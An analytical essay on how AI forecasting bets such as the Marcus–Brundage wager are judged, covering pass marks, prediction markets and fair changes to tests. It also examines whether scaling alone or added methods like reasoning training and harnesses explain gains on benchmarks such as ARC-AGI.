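| Nobel-calibre discoveries | Perhaps: solved well-known open problems | No: no new paradigm |
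| Converting proofs | Yes: many computer-checked proofs | No: nobody has run the 20 papers |

Depending on the judge, the same evidence gives a score anywhere from zero to seven. Even the lenient judge would not yet say that Brundage has won the bet, but by that judge's count Brundage would need only one or two more tasks in 15 months.

Marcus marks the tasks strictly. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he reported that no system had solved more than four of them by the end of 2025, "or maybe any", and counted this among 16 correct predictions out of the 17 he had made with high confidence for that year. In September 2026, he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Jessica Taylor's independent review, *2025 in AI predictions*, also marked his 2025 forecast correct, but she thought that AI could perhaps pass the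 reading task. She also quotes Brundage, who in 2025 expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. The judges don't seem to have ruled on any task, and they don't need to before 2028.

### How the pass mark decides the result

The proofs task has the most precise pass mark of the ten, since a system must convert all 20 papers correctly. If a system converts each paper correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors on different papers are independent, its chance of passing is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. It would probably fail, although it would probably pass if the pass mark were 18 papers.

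| Success rate per paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of at least 18 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 40% |
| 90% | 12% | 68% |
| 95% | 36% | 92% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.9% |

Both pass marks misjudge some systems. The strict one fails most systems that are correct 95 per cent of the time, and the looser one passes two in five of those that are correct only 85 per cent of the time. Testing more papers would reduce both kinds of error. Marcus and Brundage rightly call the amendment a softening, because the original wording asked for "arbitrary" proofs. Read literally, that means a system would fail the test if it failed on a single proof anywhere in mathematics.

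The number of attempts matters as much as the number of papers. If three companies each enter a system that succeeds on 95 per cent of papers, and each system gets its own 20 papers, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 74 per cent. Marcus and Brundage did not say how many attempts AI gets, or whether a system may correct its work, as human mathematicians do, after the proof checker rejects it. A system that can retry will rarely submit a proof with a gap, so the main remaining risk is that it proves something slightly different from what the paper claims.

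Longer texts cause the same difficulty in the obituary task. If a model gets each factual claim right 99 per cent of the time, a short biography with ten claims will be free of errors 90 per cent of the time, but a newspaper obituary with 40 claims only 67 per cent of the time. The original wording forbade only *obvious* hallucinations, which gives the judges some discretion, but an error that is obvious to the dead person's family may not be obvious to a judge.

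Human scores would help in setting the pass mark, because human experts make mistakes too, as newspapers' corrections to their obituaries show. In the film tests, people agreed with the official answers between 82 and 95 per cent of the time, so a judge who required 95 per cent would fail most human viewers. If the task is meant to show that a machine can do what an expert does, the pass mark should be the score that experts get under the same conditions. Anyone can set a higher mark for a machine, but they should then stop describing the task as something that people can do.

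Marcus offered to find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he also expected him to find them. This test had no human score for comparison either. If an educated adult would get 95 per cent of the prompts right, they would fail seven or eight out of 150, so a win for Marcus would not have shown that GPT-4 was any worse than a person.

The method itself has some merit. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, objected that any test covers only finitely many of the infinitely many possible questions. He thought it would be better to measure how easy a system is to break, and he believed these systems were as easy to break in 2022 as ten years earlier. A tester could measure this by counting how many new prompts it takes to find ten failures, first in the model and then in an adult volunteer. Marcus is right if it takes 15 prompts for the model and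 200 for the adult, but if the numbers are close, his day of searching has shown only that everyone makes mistakes.

### Panels, markets and numbers

In 2022, another reader of Alexander's blog proposed a way to test Marcus's film and novel tasks. A small panel would write the questions in advance and try them on people first, to see how well they do. The reader supplied sample questions and answers for *Jaws* and discussed how hard it is just to follow the plot of *Wuthering Heights*. He mocked people who called the tasks easy as gullible.

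One reply to the proposal suggested mixing human and machine answers and asking judges to tell them apart. The reader wanted to do that too, but he cared more about whether the answers were acceptable, since a machine might understand the film perfectly and still be recognizable by its style. Another reply warned that any large model would already know *Jaws* and *Wuthering Heights*, so the panel should choose something much more obscure. With that change, the proposal is better than anything in the Marcus–Brundage bet, because it would produce a human score before anyone argued about the machine's score.

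Prediction markets avoid partisan judges by appointing somebody else to decide. On Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, users bet play money on the second item of Marcus's 2029 list. The user who created the question said he would judge it himself, "not Gary Marcus". He promised to use a novel published after the model's training, include the whole text in the prompt, and ask questions instead of requesting an essay. He also had to decide what Marcus meant by "in 2029", and chose the end of the year. In April 2025 users put the chance of success at 96 per cent. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a similar question 99 per cent that January, and they gave the proofs task 90 per cent by 2030.

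These figures are high partly because of who is judging. A market's price is the chance that its judge will say yes, and the Manifold judge, like Marcus, has not set a pass mark. One participant thought the standard should be an undergraduate thesis, and another thought GPT-4 and Claude could more or less do the task already. A third was sure they could not, because ChatGPT had failed to explain a short joke. In the joke, a man passing a mental hospital hears the patients behind the fence chanting "10, 10, 10". He looks through a hole, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11". ChatGPT said the numbers had no particular meaning. Somebody later posted an answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which correctly explained that the patients were counting their victims, but by then the joke and the discussion of it were both on the web.

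Some people name a judge they trust. Taylor's list of predictions includes a $1,000 bet between Michael Druggan and a user called Ludwig on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. "Interesting" is very vague, but the bettors agreed that Litt's decision will be final. Besiroglu's bet with Litt himself relies on a journal's standards instead. It is a three-to-one bet that within five years AI will be able to write number-theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* for $100,000 or less each.

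A judge may also have a practical reason to be honest. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an Epoch researcher picked tasks from his own work and counted a success only if the AI's first attempt was good enough for him to use. If he passes bad work, he has to repair it himself. He gave AI a 10 per cent chance of reproducing a complicated interactive web page by the end of 2026 and a 50 per cent chance by late 2027. He gave it a 5 per cent chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026. But nobody else can check his verdicts, and another researcher might accept work that he would reject.

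The obvious alternative to a judge is a set of numbers. Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu, who both thought that AGI was further off than many people believed, offered an even bet that no more than one of seven events would happen before 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists them:

- a score above 80 per cent on every subject in MMLU
- a training run of more than 10^30 operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
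- a score above 90 per cent on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80 per cent on competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI based on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO)
- a robot that unloads a dishwasher in less than 1.2 times the time a person takes, without breaking anything
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles

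In February 2025 the market gave the pair an 8 per cent chance of winning. Barnett commented that they would very likely lose unless something odd happened, for example if everyone stopped publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet. He said that his AI forecasts had been too cautious and that he had not thought carefully about the thresholds. Just extending the existing trends would have shown that he and Besiroglu should expect to lose unless progress slowed a great deal. They almost certainly did lose, since leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on MATH well before the deadline and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

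Barnett could say this without arguing about what intelligence is, which is the great advantage of numerical criteria, but they still left room for dispute. The IMO Grand Challenge called for proofs that a computer can check, but some of the systems that reached gold standard in 2025 wrote theirs in ordinary language. Requiring a score above 80 per cent on *every* MMLU subject has the same weakness as requiring 20 papers out of 20, because badly written questions in one subject can decide the result. Someone would also have to define what counts as a major driving mistake.

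Even for a revenue forecast, the verdict can depend on whose figures are used. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion in a year. The organisers of the survey put the result at $30.5 billion, nearly seven times the starting figure. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that she later heard the true starting figure was probably about $6.4 billion. If so, revenue grew less than fivefold, and her forecast of nearly fourfold growth was only moderately too low.

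### Strict and lenient marking

Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how much the result can depend on the forecaster's own marking, even when she has no opponent. In January she listed five tasks that she gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about 20 per cent. If nobody had run a proper test, she would rely on the judgement of friends who understood current AI well. She also allowed the AI to spend about as much on computing as a person would charge for the same work.

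Cotra marked the list on 13 August with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, whose answers sometimes differed. One question was whether AI could organise a children's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable answered that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol answered that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but settled on "unclear". Fable's initial answer on another question was that AI could make a coherent four-minute film with two characters from a single paragraph of instructions. When Cotra asked for the best examples, she got simple scenes such as fish swimming about.

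Two results were easy to accept. AI had finished the *Pokémon* games, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. Cotra's prediction about a paper in a top mathematics journal, one of the harder tasks, was the most difficult to judge. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed the answers, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. She considered the prediction beaten "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

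By mid-August, AI had managed two of Cotra's ten tasks on a strict reading and five on a lenient one. The five were the two clear successes, the birthday party, the mathematics paper, and a simple story-based computer game that, according to the AI models' assessments, others had probably already made. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, so in seven and a half months AI had made a full year's expected progress on the lenient reading and less than half of it on the strict one. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

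The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also marks its own predictions, and its authors gave themselves five out of ten for the previous year. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* calls this tough but fair, and quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who thought they could have got away with claiming seven. Two forecasters whose published scores differ by two points may therefore differ only in how strictly they mark themselves. To compare them, someone has to mark both sets of predictions by the same rules.

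Cotra points out that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier than average for AI. Companies can train models on anything a computer can mark, so AI succeeded early at the Olympiad, but nobody has an automatic way to score how good a wedding is. A list of only precise tasks will therefore tend to exaggerate how close AI is to doing everything else, though vague tasks would let the judge see whatever he expected.

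### When it is fair to change a test

Supporters of scaling often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, or changing the test when a machine has passed it or is about to. Several commenters on Alexander's posts had this worry. One said that anyone who talks about intelligence without defining it can put the goalposts wherever they like. Another was sure that as long as machines lacked even one human ability, some people would say this proved they weren't really intelligent.

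But people also change tests for good reasons. One of the commenters quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI strategy, on the history of the self-driving car. In 1995 a car crossed the United States, steering itself for 98.2 per cent of the way. Ten years later robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course, and in 2007 others completed a course in town while obeying the traffic laws. At each stage, people learned that the previous test had left out some part of driving. It was fair for engineers to then ask for safe driving in snow and heavy traffic, because they could do so without denying that the first car had driven itself across the country.

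This suggests that a change to a test is fair if the result of the old test stands and the new terms are fixed before anyone knows how a machine will do on them. Someone who moves the goalposts breaks the first condition by making a new demand instead of admitting that the old one has been met. So does a supporter of AI who relaxes the terms after a failure and then announces a success.

Marcus acted fairly in Alexander's bet on image models, since he accepted the result before setting new prompts of his own. The amendment to the proofs task was also fair, because it made Marcus's own test easier, a mathematician suggested it, and no system had yet tried the task. But the number N is still unknown, and if the judges choose it after a system has converted some papers and failed on others, they will in effect be choosing the winner.

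Cotra's revisions are mostly harmless. In January her test required a win rate at *Slay the Spire 2* comparable to a top player's, and by August she had changed the comparison to a top player with 50 hours of practice. AI failed both versions, so the change didn't affect the result. Her verdict on the mathematics paper is more lenient than her original wording, but she published the wording and the objections next to it, so readers who disagree can judge it themselves. Taylor was stricter with herself. In 2023 she gave models a puzzle about repeating words in a 20-word sequence, and predicted that even if a model solved it, the model would probably fail some similar puzzle that is easy for people. Her prediction covered similar puzzles from the start, so she couldn't use the usual excuse of bringing them up afterwards. When models improved faster than she expected, she marked the prediction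 false.

Forecasters can move dates as well as standards. Musk earlier guessed that an AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The two predictions differ slightly, but Marcus is right that Musk had quietly pushed back the date. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no reply. A forecaster can set a new date, but should also say that the old one was wrong.

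Marcus makes a similar complaint about the word AGI in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in reply to a *Nature* essay which claimed that AGI had already arrived. They argue that the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and that some people have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. That charge is fair against anyone who swapped the demanding definition for an easier one. It is weaker against those who always meant something else by AGI, because the term never had a single agreed definition.

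The reply in *Nature* may also complicate Marcus's position in 2028. He and his co-authors write that even impressive performance on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. In the bet with Brundage, he agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. The two positions are compatible, because strong evidence can fall short of proof and writing a Pulitzer-calibre book is very different from answering a multiple-choice exam. But if the judges found that AI had done eight of the tasks, he would have to accept the result as strong evidence and, if he still denied that AI was general, explain what outweighs it.

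## What counts as "no new ideas"?

Marcus's bet with Brundage covers any AI system, however it was built. His GPT-10 prediction covers only a model that is "just like GPT-3" apart from its size. To judge that prediction, we have to ask both whether a model passes the test and whether it meets this condition, which gives four possible cases.

| | The model passes | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers only scaled it up | Marcus is wrong | Marcus is right so far, though a bigger model might still pass |
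| Engineers also changed it | No refutation: scale and the changes together were enough | No direct test, but a merely scaled model would probably fail too |

Suppose that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, explained the motives in an unpublished novel as well as human readers did. That would not refute Marcus's view that new ideas are necessary, but it would do little to support it. It would show that scale and the new ideas OpenAI used were sufficient together, but not whether scale alone would have been enough. To support Marcus, a model of the same scale would have to fail without those ideas.

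If a changed model fails, that mildly supports Marcus, since what engineers add usually helps. There are exceptions, such as training that makes a model refuse to discuss books under copyright.

All the leading commercial models have additions that GPT-3 lacked, so on a strict reading none of them can refute Marcus's prediction. How much this protects the prediction depends on what counts as an addition.

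### Where to draw the line

In May 2022, Marcus asked Miceli-Barone to define the current approach, and Miceli-Barone did so in a short tweet. Marcus then defined a paradigm shift as anything the tweet's first sentence did not cover. Under such a definition, the shorter the description of current methods, the more things count as a shift.

Marcus's own examples are more useful. He considered the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mere scaling. A paradigm shift, for him, would be a system in which a language model is only one component, alongside others such as a memory for storing and looking up explicit statements. He also mentioned MRKL, a system from AI21 that connects a language model to tools such as a calculator, and called it explicitly neurosymbolic. One of his readers raised a harder case, asking whether the paradigm shift had already happened with Memorizing Transformers, a recent design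 that gives a Transformer an external memory so that it can use much longer texts.

Supporters of scaling have defined "no new ideas" differently. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes a definition of the strong scaling hypothesis that says "we only need to scale a specific architecture". This fixes the network's design but lets engineers change how they train it. The same post reports a looser view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who thought that GPT-N plus "a few other things" could threaten humanity's existence. Alexander's fifth prediction, that AGI will need no further paradigm shift, allows even more, including sensors, longer inputs and changes as big as those between 2015 and 2022.

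### What engineers have added since GPT-3

The first addition was instruction tuning. People write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers they prefer. One can call this scaling because the network stays the same and the extra training is tiny compared with the original run, so it presumably brings out knowledge the model already had. But OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of an instruction-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, the change in training more than made up for the model being over 100 times smaller, though the small model did not know more than the large one.

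Image and sound input is the easiest addition to accept under "no new ideas", since a model cannot watch a film without it. Gwern listed Flamingo, a DeepMind model that handles images, among the advances that laboratories had made by prioritising scale. LeCun would object that learning from video requires a new way to represent what might happen next. Current models mostly avoid that problem by turning frames into tokens and answering in words.

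Extending a model's context is only partly a matter of scale. In the basic Transformer design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so going from 2,000 tokens to a million makes the input 500 times as long but requires about 250,000 times as many comparisons. Some of the methods that make this practical do the same calculation more efficiently, and these are clearly not a new paradigm. Others skip some comparisons or keep only a summary of the earlier text, so the model no longer has the same access to the full text. Memorizing Transformers describes a method that falls somewhere between the two.

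Reinforcement learning on reasoning is the most disputed of the additions. The model writes many long attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A supporter of scaling can point out that the network is still a Transformer and that laboratories still get better results by using more computation. But the model now learns from success and failure instead of predicting what somebody wrote, so the formula for loss no longer describes what the training improves. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compares the importance of this step with that of the invention of the Transformer.

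Finally, a model can now use tools. It can write a short program, have its harness run it, and read the result. One could argue that this adds no new idea, since a person with a calculator is still the same person and the model has to decide when to use the tool. However, a conventional program does the calculation by following explicit rules, and Marcus has argued on these grounds that systems such as o3 are partly neurosymbolic. He didn't invent this standard afterwards, since MRKL already met it in 2022. His argument is stronger for arithmetic than for novels, where running a program won't explain why a character lied. Software that lets a model keep notes on the characters would be closer to the memory Marcus wanted, although the notes are usually ordinary sentences.

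The table shows how one might rule on the five additions under each definition.

| Addition | "Just bigger" (Marcus) | Same network design | Alexander's fifth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Image and sound input | Not allowed on a literal reading | Allowed if the main network is unchanged | Allowed explicitly |
| Long context | Disputable | Depends on the method | Allowed explicitly |
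| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Not allowed | Allowed | Disputable |
| Tools and harnesses | Not allowed | The network may stay the same, but it no longer works alone | Disputable |

So people could disagree about whether the same model is a scaled-up GPT-3 or a new kind of system. Reasoning is the addition that matters most, because it is most often credited with the recent gains and because there is a mathematical argument about what a model can do without it.

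### What a Transformer can do in one pass

A Transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input increases the amount of computation but not the number of sequential steps.

Suppose a story describes five people in a row who swap places two at a time, and a model must work out who ends up where. The obvious method takes one step per swap. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for about a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the story, while a Transformer of fixed size has a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a result implying that no such Transformer can solve this puzzle at every length if it must answer immediately. The proof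 assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, and the conclusion also depends on a widely believed conjecture about how hard such problems are.

Writing out steps removes this limit. Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so a model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can run up to 96,000 layers in sequence. The model can also use these tokens to store intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that, with enough of them, a Transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

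These results are less helpful to Marcus than they might appear. GPT-3 already wrote one token at a time, and anyone could ask it to think step by step. The limit therefore applies to one way of using a model, and a GPT-10 with room for notes would escape it without any change to its design. Nor does the limit rule out much in practice at the length of a novel, since ten or 20 rounds might fit into 96 layers. (Some other problems, such as working out what a long computer program will do, probably have no such shortcut.)

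They don't prove that scale is enough either. They show that a network with suitable parameters exists, not that predicting text will find those parameters. GPT-3 wrote out its steps when it reasoned that Sally's dead cow would be alive again in nine months, but the steps were bad. Reinforcement learning improves such steps rather than making them possible. More steps don't always help. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

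### What ARC-AGI shows about scale

The puzzle comes from ARC-AGI, a benchmark that François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, made of coloured cells in up to 30 rows and columns. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and none requires language or facts about the world beyond what small children know, such as that objects stay in one piece. Two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97 and 98 per cent.

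ARC-AGI is the best available evidence on whether scale or new methods produced the recent gains, because models without reasoning training improved so little on it. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored about 10 per cent. getAbstract, which summarises talks and books, reports Chollet as saying that models had grown 50,000-fold while their performance stayed near zero.

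Then an early version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. The comparison is not clean, because OpenAI had trained this version on three quarters of the benchmark's public training tasks. The model also made six attempts at each task in the lower-compute setting and 1,024 in the higher-compute one.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 makes a fairer comparison. OpenAI told the organisers it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, although its training data probably included public tasks posted online. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores for o3 of 41 per cent at its low setting and 53 per cent at medium. The organisers thought simply scaling up earlier models could not easily explain the gain. But GPT-4.5 and o3 may differ in ways OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

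ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* also reports results for two xAI models. Grok 3, without reasoning, scored 5.5 per cent, while Grok 3 Mini, a smaller model that reasons, scored 16.5 per cent at almost exactly the same cost, about a cent per task. So a developer with a fixed budget could triple the score by choosing the smaller model with reasoning.

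Reasoning training did not help this much at first. ARC Prize found that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was about as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, and took about ten times as long. That comparison alone would have made the new idea seem of little use.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzles, came out in March 2025. At least two ordinary people had solved each task. The table's figures come from ARC Prize, The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* and, for the last row, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

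| System | Reasons before answering | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | About 10 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 4.4 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | No | 5.5 | 0 |
| o3, medium | Yes | 53 | 2.9 |
| o3, high | Yes | 60.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, high | Yes | 65.7 | 9.9 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | About 68 | About 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No figure | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Yes | No figure | 54 |
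| Several models combined | Yes | 94.5 | 72.9 |

The harness built by Poetiq has the model propose a solution, get feedback on it and try again. This added 23 points without any change to the model, but raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues call such methods refinement loops and consider them the main advance of 2025. They work well on ARC-AGI partly because each puzzle includes example pairs, and any proposed rule that doesn't reproduce them is wrong. There are no such pairs for testing an interpretation of a character's silence in a novel.

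Ideas can also replace size almost entirely on these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won first prize for papers in the 2025 contest, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It starts with a guess and improves it up to 16 times. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and was trained only on the puzzle it was solving, scored 20 per cent. Neither model can read text, so these results show that scale is unnecessary for ARC-AGI but leave open whether Marcus's test requires it.

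ARC-AGI also has a contamination problem. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but it can still be trained on very similar puzzles. The winning team in the 2025 contest generated 103,000 such puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think that current models' reasoning still depends on how well their training covered the subject, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way.

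The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments in which an agent must explore, work out the goal, and remember what it learns. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. A few months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

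ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. The Standard harness, which gave 62.7, carries forward notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The 37-point difference therefore comes from how the software handles memory, not from the model's size. Kurenkov said GPT-3 lacked external memory, so Marcus's side can reasonably call this a new idea. Alexander's side can reply that condensing a conversation fits more into the input, which he had exempted. The rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra is much larger than the gap between the harnesses, but outsiders don't know how much of it came from scale, so it can't settle the matter.

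The results on novels are less one-sided than those on ARC-AGI. On NoCha, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about 12 points. Reasoning training may account for much of that difference, but GPT-4o did much better than guessing without such training. Scale and instruction tuning evidently help more with stories than with coloured grids, probably because the training text contains so many stories. GPT-4.5's failure on ARC-AGI is good evidence that scale alone does not produce every kind of reasoning, but much weaker evidence that a merely bigger GPT-3 would fail to understand a novel.

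### How each side reads the record

Marcus sees these results as confirmation. In February 2025, he wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after around half a trillion dollars of investment. When GPT-4.5 came out, he wrote that he had been right all along that pure scaling would hit a wall or run into "massively diminishing returns". *Gary the Bear Doubles Down*, a blog post that quotes this line, objects that Marcus's original essay about a wall came out in 2022, the month before Google announced PaLM.

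That objection is fair about timing, but the word "pure" matters more. The 2022 essay was titled *Deep learning is hitting a wall*, and reasoning models are deep learning, so their success counts against the title's claim. But it is compatible with his narrower claim about pure scaling, which the GPT-10 prediction depends on and the ARC-AGI scores favour.

Marcus's claim that the successful systems are partly neurosymbolic is more doubtful for ARC-AGI. Chollet described o3 as searching through possible chains of reasoning for one that solves the task, perhaps with another model judging them, though he admitted that this was speculation. He called the chains programs, but stressed that they were written in ordinary language and that o3 could not run them as a computer runs code. If Chollet is right, o3 did well without the explicit symbols that Marcus thinks are necessary. Marcus would then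 have been right that something had to change but wrong about which change was needed, as he acknowledged in 2022 that he might be.

Chollet drew a bolder conclusion from o3, writing that it "proves that architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got such results by putting more computation into GPT-4. The claim about GPT-4 is well supported if it means making the model bigger and training it on more text. But the claim about architecture is an overstatement, because OpenAI had not published o3's architecture, and the improvement may have come from training an ordinary Transformer differently. Chollet prefers a design that would go further than o3, using neural networks to guide a search through explicit programs, and in that respect he is closer to Marcus than to Alexander.

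Chollet and his colleagues have often said that new ideas are needed, and their record is mixed. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) said that the benchmark remaining unbeaten after five months of prize competition was strong evidence that no solution existed yet. The o3 result came out the same month as the paper. In June 2025, when every model was failing ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize said that it could "very confidently" conclude that AGI still needed new ideas. By January 2026, Chollet and his colleagues thought that reaching the grand prize accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing it efficiently required new ideas.

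The claim that new ideas are needed is testable only if critics say in advance which changes would count as new, as Marcus did with his example of a memory for explicit statements. Critics can say that refinement loops were the new idea, but if any method that raises a score can be called a new idea afterwards, their claim can't be proved wrong. The claim that the next model will be big enough has the same fault.

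*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that scaling still works well and that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon. It describes the opposing view as mostly a hunch that such a crude strategy cannot lead to superintelligence. Many people now use "scaling" to mean spending more on every stage, including reinforcement learning and reasoning, so the article conflicts less with GPT-4.5's scores than it seems to. Marcus's prediction was about scaling in the older sense.

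### Would a new paradigm take long?

In May 2026, Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the dispute matters less than either side assumes, because needing a new paradigm would not mean AGI is far away. He lists landmarks from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022 to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and compares the list to an evolutionary tree. LeCun thinks AGI will branch off after deep learning but before the Transformer, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

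Alexander estimates the wait for the next breakthrough using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, if a years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given importance, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next one is a/(a + t). The Transformer was nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than nine years for something as important is 9/18, or a half. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that it comes sooner. For something as important as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the same calculation gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25 per cent chance of waiting about five years or less.

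Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter because there are far more researchers now, and AI systems are starting to help them. He also thinks a new paradigm would produce results quickly. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time went into building bigger models, and companies already have the computers. Laboratories have little reason to take up a new paradigm while the present one still works. He expects that if it stopped working, there would be a few months of confusion while they tried existing alternatives, and then progress would continue from the same point.

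The formula is crude, and it also gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for another breakthrough as big as the Transformer, or more than 48 for one as big as deep learning. So it supports Alexander's claim that a new paradigm could come soon, but not confidence that one will. It also estimates the wait for any breakthrough of a given size, which might not be the one AGI needs, and AGI might need two. His point about laboratories is better, and the ARC-AGI record partly supports it. Bigger models without reasoning did badly, and every major laboratory adopted reasoning within months of o3's result.

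Alexander's argument is compatible with the GPT-10 prediction. Marcus could be right that a bigger GPT-3 would never understand a novel, even if the changes needed for that took only a few years and cost little compared with the scaling. This may be what happened, if Chollet and colleagues are right to rank reasoning alongside the Transformer. Alexander's fifth prediction would also hold, since he had allowed for changes of roughly that size.

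### An experiment to isolate scale

Researchers could measure the effect of scale by training a small and a large model on the same text, with the same design and no additions. They would test both on unpublished novels, then add instruction tuning, reasoning training and a note-taking harness one at a time, repeating the tests after each. If the large model passed with no additions, Marcus would be wrong. If it passed only after one was added, the researchers would know which addition it had needed.

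The improvement might depend on both scale and reasoning training. Suppose the small model scores 5 per cent without reasoning training and 15 with it, while the large one scores 10 without it and 75 with it. Size alone adds 5 points and reasoning training alone adds 10, but together they add 70. This could easily happen, because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes finds right answers to reward, and a larger model finds more of them. Marcus would then be right about the GPT-10 prediction, though most of the improvement would have been impossible without scale.

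To run this experiment, the researchers would have to allow a longer input than GPT-3's design does. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to an exam question with another exam question, so they would also need to show it examples of questions with good answers. The training text would have to date from before about 2022, because the web now contains many answers written by reasoning models, and a network that learned to imitate those would benefit from reinforcement learning without having had any.

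Cost is the main obstacle. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a GPT-3 with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text would need about 3 × 10^27 operations. That would cost more than $4 billion on chips that do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. The resulting model would be worse than existing products, so no company has a commercial reason to spend that much on testing a design from 2020. There also may not be enough good text from before 2022 to supply the 30 trillion tokens the model would need.

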